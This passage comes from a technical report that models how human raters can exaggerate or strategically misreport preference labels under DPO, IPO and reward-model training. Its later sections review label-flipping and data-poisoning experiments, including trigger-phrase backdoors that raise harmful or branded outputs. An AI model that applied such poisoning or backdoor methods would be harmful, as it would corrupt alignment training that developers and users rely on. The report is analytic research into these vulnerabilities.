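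Even when all annotators agree on a pair, the squared loss moves the log-odds by only $1/(2\beta)$, so a large $\beta$ keeps the model near the reference policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also attributes this property to the squared loss, and the DPO loss lacks it.

IPO reduces the gain from exaggerating at a given $\beta$ but doesn't remove it, because a rater who prefers A still wants $P$ to be as high as possible. Near an even split, the log-odds of $P$ rise four times as fast as $P$, so IPO behaves like the standard method with $\beta$ four times as large. With a uniform reference policy, the pivotal misreport, which moves $P$ from 0.46 to 0.52, raises A's probability by 0.015 at $\beta=1$, 0.15 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.86 at $\beta=0.01$. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to make IPO follow the raters more closely therefore loses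 much of the protection against exaggeration.

The two methods differ more on lopsided pairs. Under the standard method, changing one vote in 100 moves the log-odds about three times as far on a 90–10 pair as on an even one. Under IPO, the same change moves the log-odds by $0.01/\beta$ on either pair.

Burying also still works under IPO. A response's reward under IPO is how often it beats, on average, responses drawn from $\mu$, so the ranking depends on how the developer sampled the pairs, as the restatement in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) makes explicit. If $\mu$ is uniform, IPO ranks responses by total win rate, as a Bradley–Terry fit does. In the first example of burying, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.01$, falsely reporting that C is better than B raises the probability of A from 24% to 90%.

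IPO also has a drawback. When each pair has one label, IPO gives every pair the same target, whether the winner was much better or barely better. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that this amplifies weak preferences and dampens strong ones.

IPO's regularization can also fail where data are missing. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not the probability of each. In an appendix example by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, raters compare only A and B, and infinitely many policies minimize the loss. These policies all have the same ratio of A to B but give a third response different probabilities. A rater who raises A's probability relative to B's could therefore still end up with a policy that produces A less often.

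### Stopping training early

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as another way to limit overfitting. Its effect on misreports is similar to that of a parameter penalty. Suppose gradient descent trains a single parameter, the change in A's log-odds from the reference policy, starting at zero. Let $t$ be the learning rate times the number of steps. If $P$ is near one-half, a misreport that raises $P$ by $\varepsilon$ changes the log-odds by about

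$$\frac{4\varepsilon}{\beta}\left(1-e^{-\beta^2t/4}\right).$$

Early in training, the misreport's effect is close to $\beta\varepsilon t$, so a smaller $\beta$ weakens it. The effect approaches $4\varepsilon/\beta$ only after long training, when a smaller $\beta$ strengthens it. The bound in the robust DPO paper by Yang and colleagues has the same form, growing with the number of steps at first and then leveling off.

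The next table compares the methods when one rater supplies a pair's only label and chooses A. The reference policy is uniform, the parameter penalties use $\lambda=0.1$, and early stopping ends training at $t=10$.

| $\beta$ | DPO, fully trained | Reward model with penalty | DPO with penalty | DPO, stopped early | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 62% | 62% | 99% |
| 1 | 100% | 84% | 84% | 90% | 62% |
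| 10 | 100% | 54% | 63% | 67% | 51% |

*Probability of A after one vote for A.*

At $\beta=0.1$, a single label still determines the outcome almost completely under IPO and the penalized reward model. Early stopping and a penalty on DPO's parameters limit this influence much more.

The 100% figures for DPO are limits that training may never approach. With plain gradient descent on one vote for A, the model reaches 99% after $t\approx103$ at $\beta=1$. At $\beta=10$ it would take $t\approx10^{18}$, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the reward gap grows. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues used Adam, an optimizer that enlarges small gradients, and ran it for 18,000 steps on a problem with three parameters. This setup probably helps explain why they saw DPO reach the extreme at every $\beta$.

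Ordinary language model training is much shorter. *The Alignment Paradox* reports a test in which a 7-billion-parameter model made one pass through 3,000 comparisons. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.05 raised the rate of confident hallucinations only from 7.16% to 7.64%. For a fully trained policy with no other constraint, the same reduction would quadruple every change in log-odds from the reference. The hallucination rate measures those changes only indirectly, but its small increase suggests that brief training weakens the effect of $\beta$. A rater's gain at $\beta=0.1$ may therefore be well below what the formula for the optimal policy predicts.

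## What happens when many raters misreport

Most of the examples so far had one misreporting rater and a crowd whose answers stayed fixed. If misreporting pays for one rater, though, it usually pays for others. This section looks for the point where nobody can do better by changing their own report while everyone else's stays the same, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Hao and Duan also model many strategic raters, but theirs seek weight in the aggregation and not a particular policy. (The worked figures, the formula for converting ideals and the results on mutual burying are original calculations. The theorems on voting by averages are published.)

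### Two responses become a head count

With two responses, a rater does best by always choosing the one they prefer, whatever the other raters do, so everyone with a preference exaggerates. The pooled frequency of A then equals the share of comparisons that A's supporters supply. If everyone labels equally often, this is the fraction of raters who prefer A.

Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer A and sincerely choose it 60% of the time. The other 40% strongly prefer B and choose A only 10% of the time. Sincere answers give

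$$P=0.6(0.6)+0.4(0.1)=0.40,$$

so B has the higher reward. If everyone exaggerates, $P=0.60$ and A has it. B's supporters exaggerate too, but they were already choosing B almost every time, so doing so lowers $P$ by only 0.04, while A's supporters raise it by 0.24. Not everyone has to take part. A overtakes B once 42% of its supporters exaggerate, or 58% if all of B's supporters do the same.

With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, the model's probability of producing A rises from 40% to 60%. Each of A's supporters has a utility gap of 0.41 and gains 0.08, while each of B's supporters has a gap of 2.20 and loses 0.44. Average utility across all raters falls by 0.13. At $\beta=0.1$, the probability of A rises from 2% to 98%, and average utility falls by 0.61.

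Exaggeration sometimes helps the group. If all the raters mildly preferred A, the model would produce A 60% of the time with sincere answers and 100% of the time with exaggerated ones, which they would all prefer. Exaggeration also raises average utility when raters are split but both sides care equally, because the model then follows the majority more closely.

*Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017) describes how voters might reach this point in a two-candidate election decided by ratings. Suppose the authorities also publish how many voters rated each candidate above the other, and the majority sees that its favorite lost. Those voters then have an obvious reason to use extreme ratings next time, and the election turns into majority rule.

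Asking raters how much better the winner is may not help, because they can exaggerate that too. Nuñez and Laslier (2014) prove in *Preference intensity representation* that, in large elections, two voting rules that add up points are strategically equivalent if they have the same extreme ballots. A scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" has the same two extremes as a plain vote, so by analogy strategic raters would ignore the grades in between. *Overstating* adds that voters in small electorates need not overstate, but extra grades still make little difference to who can win.

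### Whether losing intensity is a harm

Counting votes ignores how strongly each rater prefers a response. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if every rater always picks the response they prefer and supplies the same share of the labels for every pair, training on the pooled labels gives the same expected utility as following a randomly chosen rater. They prove that total welfare can then be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable. This happens when a small group with a very strong preference faces a large majority that weakly disagrees.

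They did not find that pattern when they estimated individual preferences from four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. In all four, the procedure lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable welfare. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mostly about how much things matter rather than which way to decide. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because they estimated the intensity of each person's preferences from how consistently that person chose.

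If consistency is a poor measure of how strongly raters prefer an option, a head count discards less useful information. Ghafouri and colleagues give a reason to doubt that measure besides carelessness and caution: a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer very consistently, but will be answering a different question from a rater who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". The 40% who almost always chose B might have had a clearer criterion in mind rather than a stronger preference.

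Sincere answers also capture only part of how strongly raters prefer one option, because no rater can choose an option less than 0% of the time, however strongly they prefer the other. Suppose 80% of raters choose A 65% of the time and the other 20% choose it once in a thousand comparisons. The pooled frequency is 0.52, so A wins when everyone answers sincerely, although the average utility gap is 0.89 in favor of B.

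Some people would want a head count anyway. Xiao and colleagues, in their paper on social choice, recommend fitting to each pair's majority verdict, which guarantees first place to any response that a majority prefers to each alternative. By that standard, the result from sincere answers in the 60–40 example was the wrong one. Universal exaggeration is also fairer in one respect than exaggeration by a few, because raters who understand the system no longer gain influence at the expense of those who answer sincerely.

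Still, we can argue that the loss is a harm without comparing different people's feelings. Suppose there are many prompts like the 60–40 example, and each rater is in the mild majority on 60% of them and in the intense minority on the other 40%. When everyone exaggerates at $\beta=1$, each rater gains 0.08 on the first kind of prompt and loses 0.44 on the second, an average loss of 0.13 per prompt. Every rater would be better off if all of them were sincere, even though each still gains by exaggerating. The only assumption needed is that a person answers more consistently on questions they care about more, which is fairly well supported. This seems to be the best reason to regret the loss, at least where the same raters label many kinds of prompts.

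Exaggeration also evades a check that Ghafouri and colleagues propose, which is to repeat questions to find answers that reflect no real preference. A rater who always picks the shorter response will pass whether or not they care about length.

### Raters who want a mixture

Most of the raters so far wanted as much of their favorite response as possible, but on some questions people may want a mixture. Suppose A is a cautious answer to a medical question and B is a direct one. Five raters each supply a fifth of the comparisons, and they want the model to answer cautiously 10%, 20%, 30%, 90% and 95% of the time. Each is happier the closer the model gets to their ideal. As before, $\beta=1$ and the reference policy is uniform, so the model answers cautiously as often as the pooled comparisons favor A.

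If all five report A at their ideal frequency, the model is cautious 49% of the time. The first three find this too high and do better by never choosing A, while the other two find it too low and do better by always choosing A. The model is then cautious 40% of the time, and this doesn't change because neither group can shift its reports any further.

Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, solve this game for any number of voters. Let $b_i$ be voter $i$'s ideal. Order the voters from the highest ideal to the lowest, and let $W_k$ be the combined share of the first $k$. The game has exactly one equilibrium outcome:

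$$P^*=\operatorname{median}(b_1,\dots,b_n,\,W_1,\dots,W_{n-1}).$$

With five equal shares, the $W$s are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Sorting them together with the ideals gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, **0.4**, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, and the middle value is 0.4.

The proof uses the fact that, at any equilibrium outcome $y$, voters with ideals above $y$ report 1 and voters with ideals below $y$ report 0. So $y$ must equal the combined share of voters whose ideals exceed it, leaving aside any voters whose ideal is exactly $y$. As $y$ rises, that share can only fall, so the two can be equal at only one value of $y$.

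Sometimes one rater gets exactly the result they want. If the third rater's ideal were 45% instead of 30%, the median would be 0.45. The two raters with high ideals would still always choose A, contributing 0.40 to the pooled frequency, and the remaining raters would still never choose it. The third rater would add the missing 0.05 by choosing A in a quarter of their comparisons.

Renault and Trannoy (2011) report in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* that in every equilibrium of this game, no coalition of voters can make all its members better off by changing their reports together.

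#### The link to medians

The formula resembles a 1980 result by Hervé Moulin about rules that choose a point on a line using only the voters' ideal points. Moulin showed that the rules that are efficient, treat voters equally and give nobody a reason to lie about their ideal are those that take the median of the $n$ ideals and $n-1$ fixed numbers. Núñez and Xefteris (2017), in *Implementation via approval mechanisms*, call these fixed numbers phantoms.

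When all shares are equal, raters who all manipulate the average end up, in equilibrium, with the same model as honest raters would under Moulin's median rule with phantoms $1/n, 2/n, \dots, (n-1)/n$. With unequal shares the match is less exact, because the numbers $W_k$ then depend on which raters have the highest ideals.

#### How far the outcome can move

In a large group, the equilibrium is the frequency $y$ for which a share $y$ of the raters have ideals above $y$. Suppose ideals are spread evenly between 0% and 40%. The average ideal is 20%, but the equilibrium is about 29%, because about 29% of the raters have ideals above 29%. Renault and Trannoy explain that the outcome shifts upward in cases like this because voters with ideals near zero can hardly exaggerate downward, while those with more moderate ideals have plenty of room to exaggerate upward.

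They also prove a limit on the shift. If the average ideal is $\mu$, then in a large population

$$1-\sqrt{1-\mu}\;\le\;y\;\le\;\sqrt{\mu}.$$

When $\mu=0.5$, the outcome lies between 0.29 and 0.71, whereas the median ideal, which majority voting would choose, could be almost anywhere. This is why averaging can be seen as a protection for minorities. If 60% of raters want no cautious answers and 40% want only cautious answers, majority voting produces no cautious answers, while averaging makes 40% of answers cautious.

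Real behavior seems to fall between sincere reporting and the equilibrium, though the evidence doesn't come from people labeling text. French companies pay a training tax that they can divide among schools and programs, so the overall split is a weighted average of their individual splits. Renault and Trannoy note that companies, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution, as the theory predicts. But they also cite a laboratory experiment by Marchese and Montefiori that found no strong misreporting, with outcomes between the sincere and the strategic ones.

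#### How β and the reference policy convert the ideals

When $\beta$ isn't 1 or the reference policy isn't uniform, the model's frequency no longer equals the pooled frequency. A rater who wants the model to produce A with probability $b_i$ then wants the pooled frequency to be

$$a_i=\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{b_i}{1-b_i}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]\right),$$

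which comes from solving the two-response formula for $P$. The model's probability of A always rises with $P$, so a rater with one ideal for the model also has one ideal for $P$. The theorem applies with $a_i$ in place of $b_i$, and the two-response formula then converts the result back into a probability for the model.

| $\beta$ | Reference probability of a cautious answer | Equilibrium pooled frequency | Model's probability of a cautious answer |
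|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.40 | 49% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.48 | 30% |
| 1 | 80% | 0.40 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.44 | 30% |

*Equilibria for the five raters with ideals of 10%, 20%, 30%, 90% and 95%.*

A weak penalty favors the median rater. At $\beta=0.1$, a small change in the pooled frequency changes the model a lot, so all five converted ideals lie close together, between 0.41 and 0.57 in the two examples. They fall between the phantoms 0.4 and 0.6, so the median of the whole list is the median rater's ideal. That rater therefore gets the outcome they want, exactly 30%, with either reference policy. With a strong penalty, everyone except those happy with the reference policy exaggerates as much as they can, and the model still stays close to the reference policy.

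A weak penalty also removes the protection for minorities. In the example with 60% of raters at one extreme and 40% at the other, the pooled frequency is 0.40 for any $\beta$. But at $\beta=0.1$ with a uniform reference policy, the trained policy gives the cautious answers the minority prefers only 2% of the time.

### When both sides bury each other's favorite

With three responses, the equilibrium can include flips. Suppose half the raters rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them B, A, C. Everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at $u=0.5$ and C at 0. Raters compare all three pairs equally often, each rater supplies a tiny share of the comparisons, and the reference policy is uniform.

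If everyone names the better response every time, A and B tie and C loses all its comparisons. The fully trained model then never produces C, and everyone's expected utility is 0.75. But in that situation each of A's supporters gains by reporting that C is better than B. For this pair, the small-share rule says that an A supporter gains by burying B when

$$(1-u)\,\pi_A\pi_B>\pi_A\pi_C+2u\,\pi_B\pi_C.$$

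This condition has the same form as the earlier betting condition for a deployed winner, with products of probabilities in place of the chances of close races. When $\pi_C=0$, the right side is zero, so burying is worthwhile. B's supporters have the same reason to report that C is better than A.

As more raters bury, C becomes more common and the right side grows. By symmetry A and B stay equally likely, so each has probability $m$, and C has probability $c$. With $u=0.5$, burying stops helping a rater when $0.5m^2=2mc$, or $m=4c$. The probabilities sum to one, so $9c=1$. The model therefore produces C one time in nine, although every rater ranks it last, and everyone's expected utility falls from 0.75 to 0.67. Both groups would benefit from an agreement not to bury, but each rater would then have a reason to break it.

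The amount of burying needed to reach this point depends on $\beta$. If raters bury in a fraction $f$ of the comparisons where they could, C wins $f/2$ of its comparisons with each rival. The fitted odds of A over C are $(2-f)/f$, and the policy's odds are that number raised to the power $1/\beta$. Setting the policy's odds to 4 gives

$$f=\frac{2}{1+4^\beta}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$ this is 93%. When the penalty is this weak, responses with even a slightly lower reward almost never appear, so C doesn't become common enough to deter raters from burying until they do it nearly every time.

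The small-share rule assumes that all pairs are nearly even. This is accurate at $\beta=0.1$, where A beats C about 53% of the time in the equilibrium data, but poor at $\beta=1$, where the same calculation gives A an 80% win rate. The results below use the exact effect of each vote on the fitted rewards.

| $\beta$ | Burying by the rule | Burying, exact | Probability of C, exact | Expected utility, exact |
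|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 18% | 4.6% | 0.715 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 64% | 10.1% | 0.674 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 93% | 11.1% | 0.667 |

Raters stop sooner than the rule predicts because the rule again understates the effect of flips on lopsided pairs. The figures also assume training to the optimum.

For other values of $u$, the rule gives C a probability of $(1-u)/(3+3u)$ and each rater a loss of $(1-u)/6$, so raters who like their second choice nearly as much as their first do little harm. If raters place no value on their second choice, burying continues until the model produces all three responses equally often.

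#### When only the winner matters

Raters limit their burying in this example because they can see that each extra flip raises the chance of getting C. They lose that warning if the developer deploys only the top response. If all the raters in the two equal camps bury, all three responses tie, and a few sincere supporters of C are enough to make it win.

*5 general voting pathologies*, a forum post, gives an example with 100 voters under the Borda count, which ranks candidates just as a Bradley–Terry fit does when all pairs are equally common. Forty-nine voters prefer A to B to D, 48 prefer B to A to D, and three prefer D to A to B. Sincere ballots give A 149 points, B 145 and D 6. If B's supporters move A to last place on their ballots, the totals become 101, 145 and 54, and B wins. If A's supporters respond by moving B to last place, A gets 101 points, B 96 and D 103. D then wins, although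 97 of the 100 voters truly prefer both other candidates.

*The DH3 "Dark Horse plus 3 rivals" pathology*, from a website that promotes range voting, argues that three strong rivals and one disliked candidate make such an outcome certain. That claim is too strong if voters can anticipate the result. In the 100-voter example, two of B's supporters, who prefer A to D, could make A win by returning to sincere ballots. The laboratory evidence is also milder. *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues, 1996) found that a candidate who would lose to each rival head-to-head won occasionally under every voting rule tested, though close three-way races were common under the Borda count.

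### More than one equilibrium

There is only one equilibrium outcome when there are two responses or when the raters want a mixture. With three responses there can be several, and which one the raters reach may depend on what they expect.

If everyone in the same two groups values their second choice at $u=0.6$, and $\beta=0.1$, there are at least three equilibria. One is symmetric, and the model produces A and B 46% of the time each and C 8%. In another, A's supporters always bury B, while B's supporters bury A in 81% of the comparisons where they could. The model then produces A 74% of the time, B 20% and C 5.5%. A's supporters have an expected utility of 0.86 and B's supporters 0.65, whereas sincere reports would give everyone 0.80. A third equilibrium reverses the roles of A and B.

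The symmetric equilibrium is fragile. B's supporters gain from burying A when

$$(1-u)\,\pi_A\pi_B>\pi_B\pi_C+2u\,\pi_A\pi_C.$$

If A gets slightly ahead, $\pi_A\pi_C$ exceeds $\pi_B\pi_C$. When $u$ is above one-half, this makes the right side larger for B's supporters than for A's, so B's supporters have less reason to bury and A's lead grows. When $u$ is below one-half, the opposite happens and the two groups return to an even split. At exactly one-half, the two conditions are identical, so the rule also allows uneven splits, such as 67% for A, 24% for B and 9% for C.

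Two equally large groups with exactly opposite preferences can end up with a model that strongly favors one group because of an early lead. Someone who saw only the labels might conclude that A was more popular.

When only the top response counts, expectations matter even more. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, define an equilibrium as an election result that justifies the voters' beliefs about which candidates are in contention. They prove that an equilibrium always exists and that the set of equilibria can differ greatly between voting systems. Myerson, in *Comparison of Scoring Rules in Poisson Voting Games*, shows that beliefs can keep even a candidate whom everyone dislikes in contention under rules that mainly let voters punish their least favorite.

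In the experiments by Forsythe and colleagues, most votes were consistent with a single equilibrium by the end of a series of elections, but different groups of voters settled on different equilibria. Raters who label in several rounds might also coordinate over time if they could see the results.

### What raters would have to know or learn

How much a rater needs to know varies greatly between these cases. A rater who exaggerates on two responses needs to know only which one they prefer. A rater who wants a mixture needs to know whether the model will produce too much or too little of A. Only someone whose ideal is close to the outcome has to know more. Renault and Trannoy assume that everyone knows all the ideals and shares, but in other work they found that a large population reaches the same outcome without this knowledge.

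Raters could learn which way to push by trying the current model, but they might overshoot. In the large group with ideals spread evenly between 0% and 40%, suppose the current model is cautious 20% of the time. Half the raters want more caution and always choose A, while the other half never do. If the developer trains only on the new labels, the next model is cautious 50% of the time. Everyone then wants less caution, so the following model is never cautious. Then everyone wants more, so the model after that is always cautious. The group never reaches the equilibrium of 29%. Mutual burying can cycle in the same way. If everyone buries C when it is rare and stops when it is common, C's probability alternates between zero and one-third.

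Pooling old labels with new ones makes these swings smaller, since each round then changes the total less. Having only a few raters react at a time also makes them smaller.

Burying requires a good estimate of how often the trained model will produce C. Language models rarely repeat themselves word for word, so a rater would have to sort sampled answers into types and count them. With 200 samples, an estimate near 11% has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is small enough for the estimate to be useful. The rater would also have to know that the developer fits a single set of rewards to all the pairs, because a vote on B against C can help A only under such a fit.

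Most raters probably don't know how training combines their answers, and those who do have little to gain individually. Someone who supplies 0.1% of the comparisons on a pair gains at most about 0.0003 units of utility from exaggerating at $\beta=1$ with a uniform reference policy, which is too little to justify the time spent sampling answers from the model. But always naming the preferred response takes no extra effort, and many raters may do it because they think they are supposed to. The results are therefore much more likely to drift toward a head count of which response raters prefer than to reflect widespread mutual burying, unless an organized group does the calculations and tells its members how to answer.

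## What experiments with changed labels show

Several groups of researchers have changed some of the labels in a preference dataset, retrained a model on them and measured the difference. Their results test some of the predictions of the small models. But most of these researchers chose which labels to change with the whole dataset in view, and none of them studied a rater who wanted a model more to their own taste. (The conversions from labels to numbers of raters, and the predictions compared with the results, are original calculations.)

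### Promoting one response

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a set of about 30,000 comparisons of how harmful two answers are, and fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the result as a Bradley–Terry reward model. They tried to promote the response that scored lowest under a reward model trained on the original labels. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, raised that response above other responses with a 100% success rate. Flipping the same share was also enough to push the best-scoring response below the others.

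They also trained policies with RLHF on the altered reward models. They picked a random target response that the policy would otherwise have chosen less than 1% of the time. The policy chose it 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, 93.5% with 3%, and 99% with 5%. They ran the language model experiments only once because of the computing required, so the half-point difference between the first two figures could easily be noise.

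Nearly all of the change had happened by 1%, the smallest share tested with RLHF. The two-response formula gives this pattern when the KL penalty is weak, because widening the reward gap barely changes the policy once the target's reward is well above the other response's. There are no results between 0 and 1%, so we can't tell where the jump occurs.

Wu and colleagues attribute the small number of flips to the fairly limited set of prompts and responses in the data, which means that many comparisons involve responses identical or very similar to the target. In the small models, the share that matters is the share of comparisons relevant to one response. Ninety labels could be a large share of those comparisons even though they are a tiny share of the dataset.

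Other tasks needed many more flips. The figures below for simulated robots, Atari games and Amazon product reviews come from five runs each.

| Task | Labels flipped | Success in promoting the target |
|---|---|---|
| Safety comparisons, LLaMA-7B | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product reviews, neural network | 1% | 60–70% |
| Product reviews, neural network | 5% | 100% |
| Product reviews, linear model | 10% | 100% |
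| Simulated robot (Hopper) | 5% | over 60% |
| Simulated robot (Hopper) | 10% | about 90% |
| Simulated robots (Reacher, Walker2D) | 10% | just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% at best |

On the product reviews, attacking the linear model took twice as many flipped labels as attacking the neural network. This fits the theoretical result of Kusaka and colleagues that an attack can require fewer flips when training is allowed to change the features, although the two models also differ in other ways.

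Lowering a target was somewhat easier than raising one in the robot tasks. In Hopper, flipping 1% of the labels lowered the target almost every time. These results support part of the argument for burying, that a few flips can push a rival down. Whether burying is worthwhile also depends on which response rises in the rival's place, which the success rates don't measure.

### Making answers longer

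Kusaka and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in two datasets to favor longer answers, then trained entire models with DPO at $\beta=0.1$ for three passes through the data. They compared each model's answer lengths with those of a model trained on the original labels. They repeated the test with smaller sets of flips that their theory treats as roughly equivalent.

| Dataset | Model | Increase in length, 5% flipped | Increase in length, fewer flipped |
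|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 40% (4.3% flipped) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 29% | 29% (4.5% flipped) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 25% | 37% (4.6% flipped) |
| Anthropic HH | Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 27% (3.5% flipped) |
| Anthropic HH | Llama-2-7b | 108% | 87% (3.5% flipped) |
| Anthropic HH | Llama-2-13b | 163% | 127% (4.0% flipped) |

Every model wrote longer answers, but the exact figures may be unreliable because they average the percentage change on each prompt. A few answers that started out very short can dominate that average, since an answer that grows from 10 words to 100 counts as a 900% increase. The standard errors for the two Llama models on Anthropic HH with 5% of labels flipped are 36 and 55 percentage points.

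The Llama-2-13b result on PKU-SafeRLHF is also odd, since fewer flips produced a larger increase. Each figure's standard error is only one point, but it probably reflects variation between prompts. Kusaka and colleagues don't state how many times they trained each model, so the difference could be ordinary variation between training runs.

The two-response model predicts a large effect here. On an evenly split pair, moving 5% of the votes to the longer response raises its reward by 0.20 relative to the shorter one. At $\beta=0.1$, that adds 2.0 to the policy's log-odds of choosing the longer response, raising its probability from 50% to 88%. A policy that favored length this strongly would write noticeably longer answers, as these models did. The prediction can't be checked more closely because the formula covers a choice between two fixed responses, while the models in the experiment wrote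 freely.

On Anthropic HH, about 11 of the 115 raters would have to always choose the longer response to change 5% of the labels, or 8,040. The average rater made about 1,470 comparisons, and one whose sincere choices had nothing to do with length would change about half of those, or 740. Even then the effect might be smaller, because these raters could change only the labels on pairs assigned to them.

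Min and colleagues made similar changes to 15,000 comparisons, flipping 6.56% of the labels to favor longer answers in one test and 4.17% to favor flattery in another. They wanted to see whether a developer could find the altered labels, so they trained reward models but not policies.

### Careless flips

*Aligning to Illusions*, by a different Wu (2026), flipped labels in the Anthropic HH data at random, which resembles carelessness more than strategy. It trained reward models from DeBERTa (86 million parameters, five runs per setting) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion parameters, three runs per setting). The average reward margin between preferred and rejected responses in the test data fell to half its original size when 16% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

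A single pair gives a prediction to compare with these figures. Flipping a fraction $f$ of its labels at random changes the pooled frequency from $P$ to

$$(1-f)P+f(1-P).$$

The fitted reward gap then halves at $f=25\%$, the maximum, if the pair is almost evenly split, at 19% if the votes are 90–10, and at 8% if they are 99–1. The DeBERTa result is within this range, but the Gemma result is above it, so the larger network is more robust to random flips than the formula allows.

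Random flips also raised the correlation between an answer's length and its reward, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. In a linear model, random flips shrink all the weights by about the same factor, which should leave this correlation roughly unchanged. So careless raters might weaken a neural reward model and also make it rely more on superficial features.

To test the effect on outputs, Wu had another model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each altered reward model to select the best answer to each prompt. Selection helped less as more labels were flipped. With 50% flipped, the labels carry no information, and the original reward model scored the selected answers no higher than random ones.

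Noisy labels also harm DPO. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that DPO's performance fell rapidly as the share of flipped labels rose, in tests where some pairs were more likely to be flipped than others. In simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that flips tied to an irrelevant feature could pull the direction DPO learned away from the true preference. This agrees with the earlier argument that misreports about one feature add up.

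More flips don't always make a model worse. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped labels where a trained model disagreed with the recorded choice, changing 25% of the labels in Anthropic HH and 20% in TL;DR, a summarization dataset. DPO on the resulting labels improved the starting model more than DPO on the original labels. Many of the flips presumably corrected mistakes.

### Clear pairs and close pairs

Experiments have produced conflicting results about which labels matter most. With fixed features, each label pulls the reward weights in the direction of the feature difference between the two options compared. The strength of that pull along the direction of the original reward is the pair's reward gap, so labels on clear pairs should matter more than labels on close ones.

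Suppose the reward gaps follow a normal distribution centered on zero and every label agrees with the original reward. The 25% of pairs with the largest gaps, in either direction, contribute 52% of the total pull. Flipping their labels would cancel the pull of the other pairs and leave almost no signal. Random flipping would have the same effect only if it changed half of all labels.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, found almost exactly this in DPO runs on Mistral 7B, using 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness from Anthropic HH. Flipping the 25% of labels on the pairs that a model trained on clean data separated most clearly had about the same effect on harmfulness as flipping 50% at random. The calculation is too crude to expect such close agreement, and the test covered only one model and 200 prompts.

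Wu found the opposite with reward models. Flipping the labels of the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. For DeBERTa, flipping the closest pairs reversed the predicted preference on 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% for flipping the clearest pairs. Under the same normal distribution, the closest 30% contribute 7% of the pull and the clearest 30% contribute 58%, so flipping the clearest pairs should have done far more damage.

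This is the clearest contradiction between the small models and an experiment. A large network might learn the clear pairs with changed labels as a special case, without changing how it scores other responses. But that wouldn't explain why the DPO runs had the opposite result. Until someone runs both tests on the same data and model, the best evidence that votes on lopsided pairs have more leverage comes from leaderboards.

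### Trigger phrases and the KL penalty

Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels and, in most of their experiments, also added a fixed phrase to the affected prompts. They then measured how harmful the model's answers were when the phrase was present. With the phrase, flipping a well-chosen 0.5% of the labels (about 212) had a similar effect to flipping 4–5% at random. A rater who only labels pairs can't edit prompts, and without the phrase, even well-chosen flips had to reach about 25% of the data.

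Much of this difference is due to the small models. All the training examples with the phrase had flipped labels, so the attacker supplied all the data on how to respond to it. Without the phrase, honest labels on similar prompts counteract the altered ones.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also varied $\beta$ in tests on Llama 2 7B with the trigger phrase and 4% or 5% of the data altered. A smaller $\beta$ and more epochs each increased the effect. Both results agree with the earlier formulas for pivotal misreports and early stopping. They did not vary $\beta$ for plain flips or test the prediction that a very small $\beta$ eliminates the gain for a rater whose side stays in the minority.

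The effect of altered data also depends on the model being trained. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train 22 models on Anthropic HH data, with 3% of the examples altered by adding a trigger phrase to the prompt and a brand or political topic to the preferred response. When the phrase was present, the average increase in mentions of the brand or topic ranged from less than one percentage point for Yi-1.5-9b to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. This report's small models describe fully trained policies and can't account for such a wide range.

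Fu and colleagues also report a log-linear relationship between the share of altered data and the effect, whereas the small-share formula predicts a proportional one. They rewrote responses as well as adding a phrase, so their result is weak evidence about relabeling.

A change in the reward model doesn't always change the policy. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) added comparisons that favored mentions of particular entities, then trained policies by best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of several sampled answers. None of the attacks changed the policy as intended when the reward model's preference for the added responses was below a certain strength. This cutoff resembles the threshold for a developer who deploys only the top response.

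### Feedback from ordinary users

Some developers also train on their users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "Love" reactions to Meta AI's messages. The developers used it with reward models for helpfulness and safety to train a single policy. They filtered the data only lightly and kept adversarial examples.

Only about 0.1% of messages received a Love reaction, so someone who gave every message a Love reaction would supply as many as about a thousand average users who each received the same number of messages. The Bradley–Terry formulas don't apply directly to ratings of single messages, but a person who reacts more readily could gain influence in a similar way to a rater who exaggerates.

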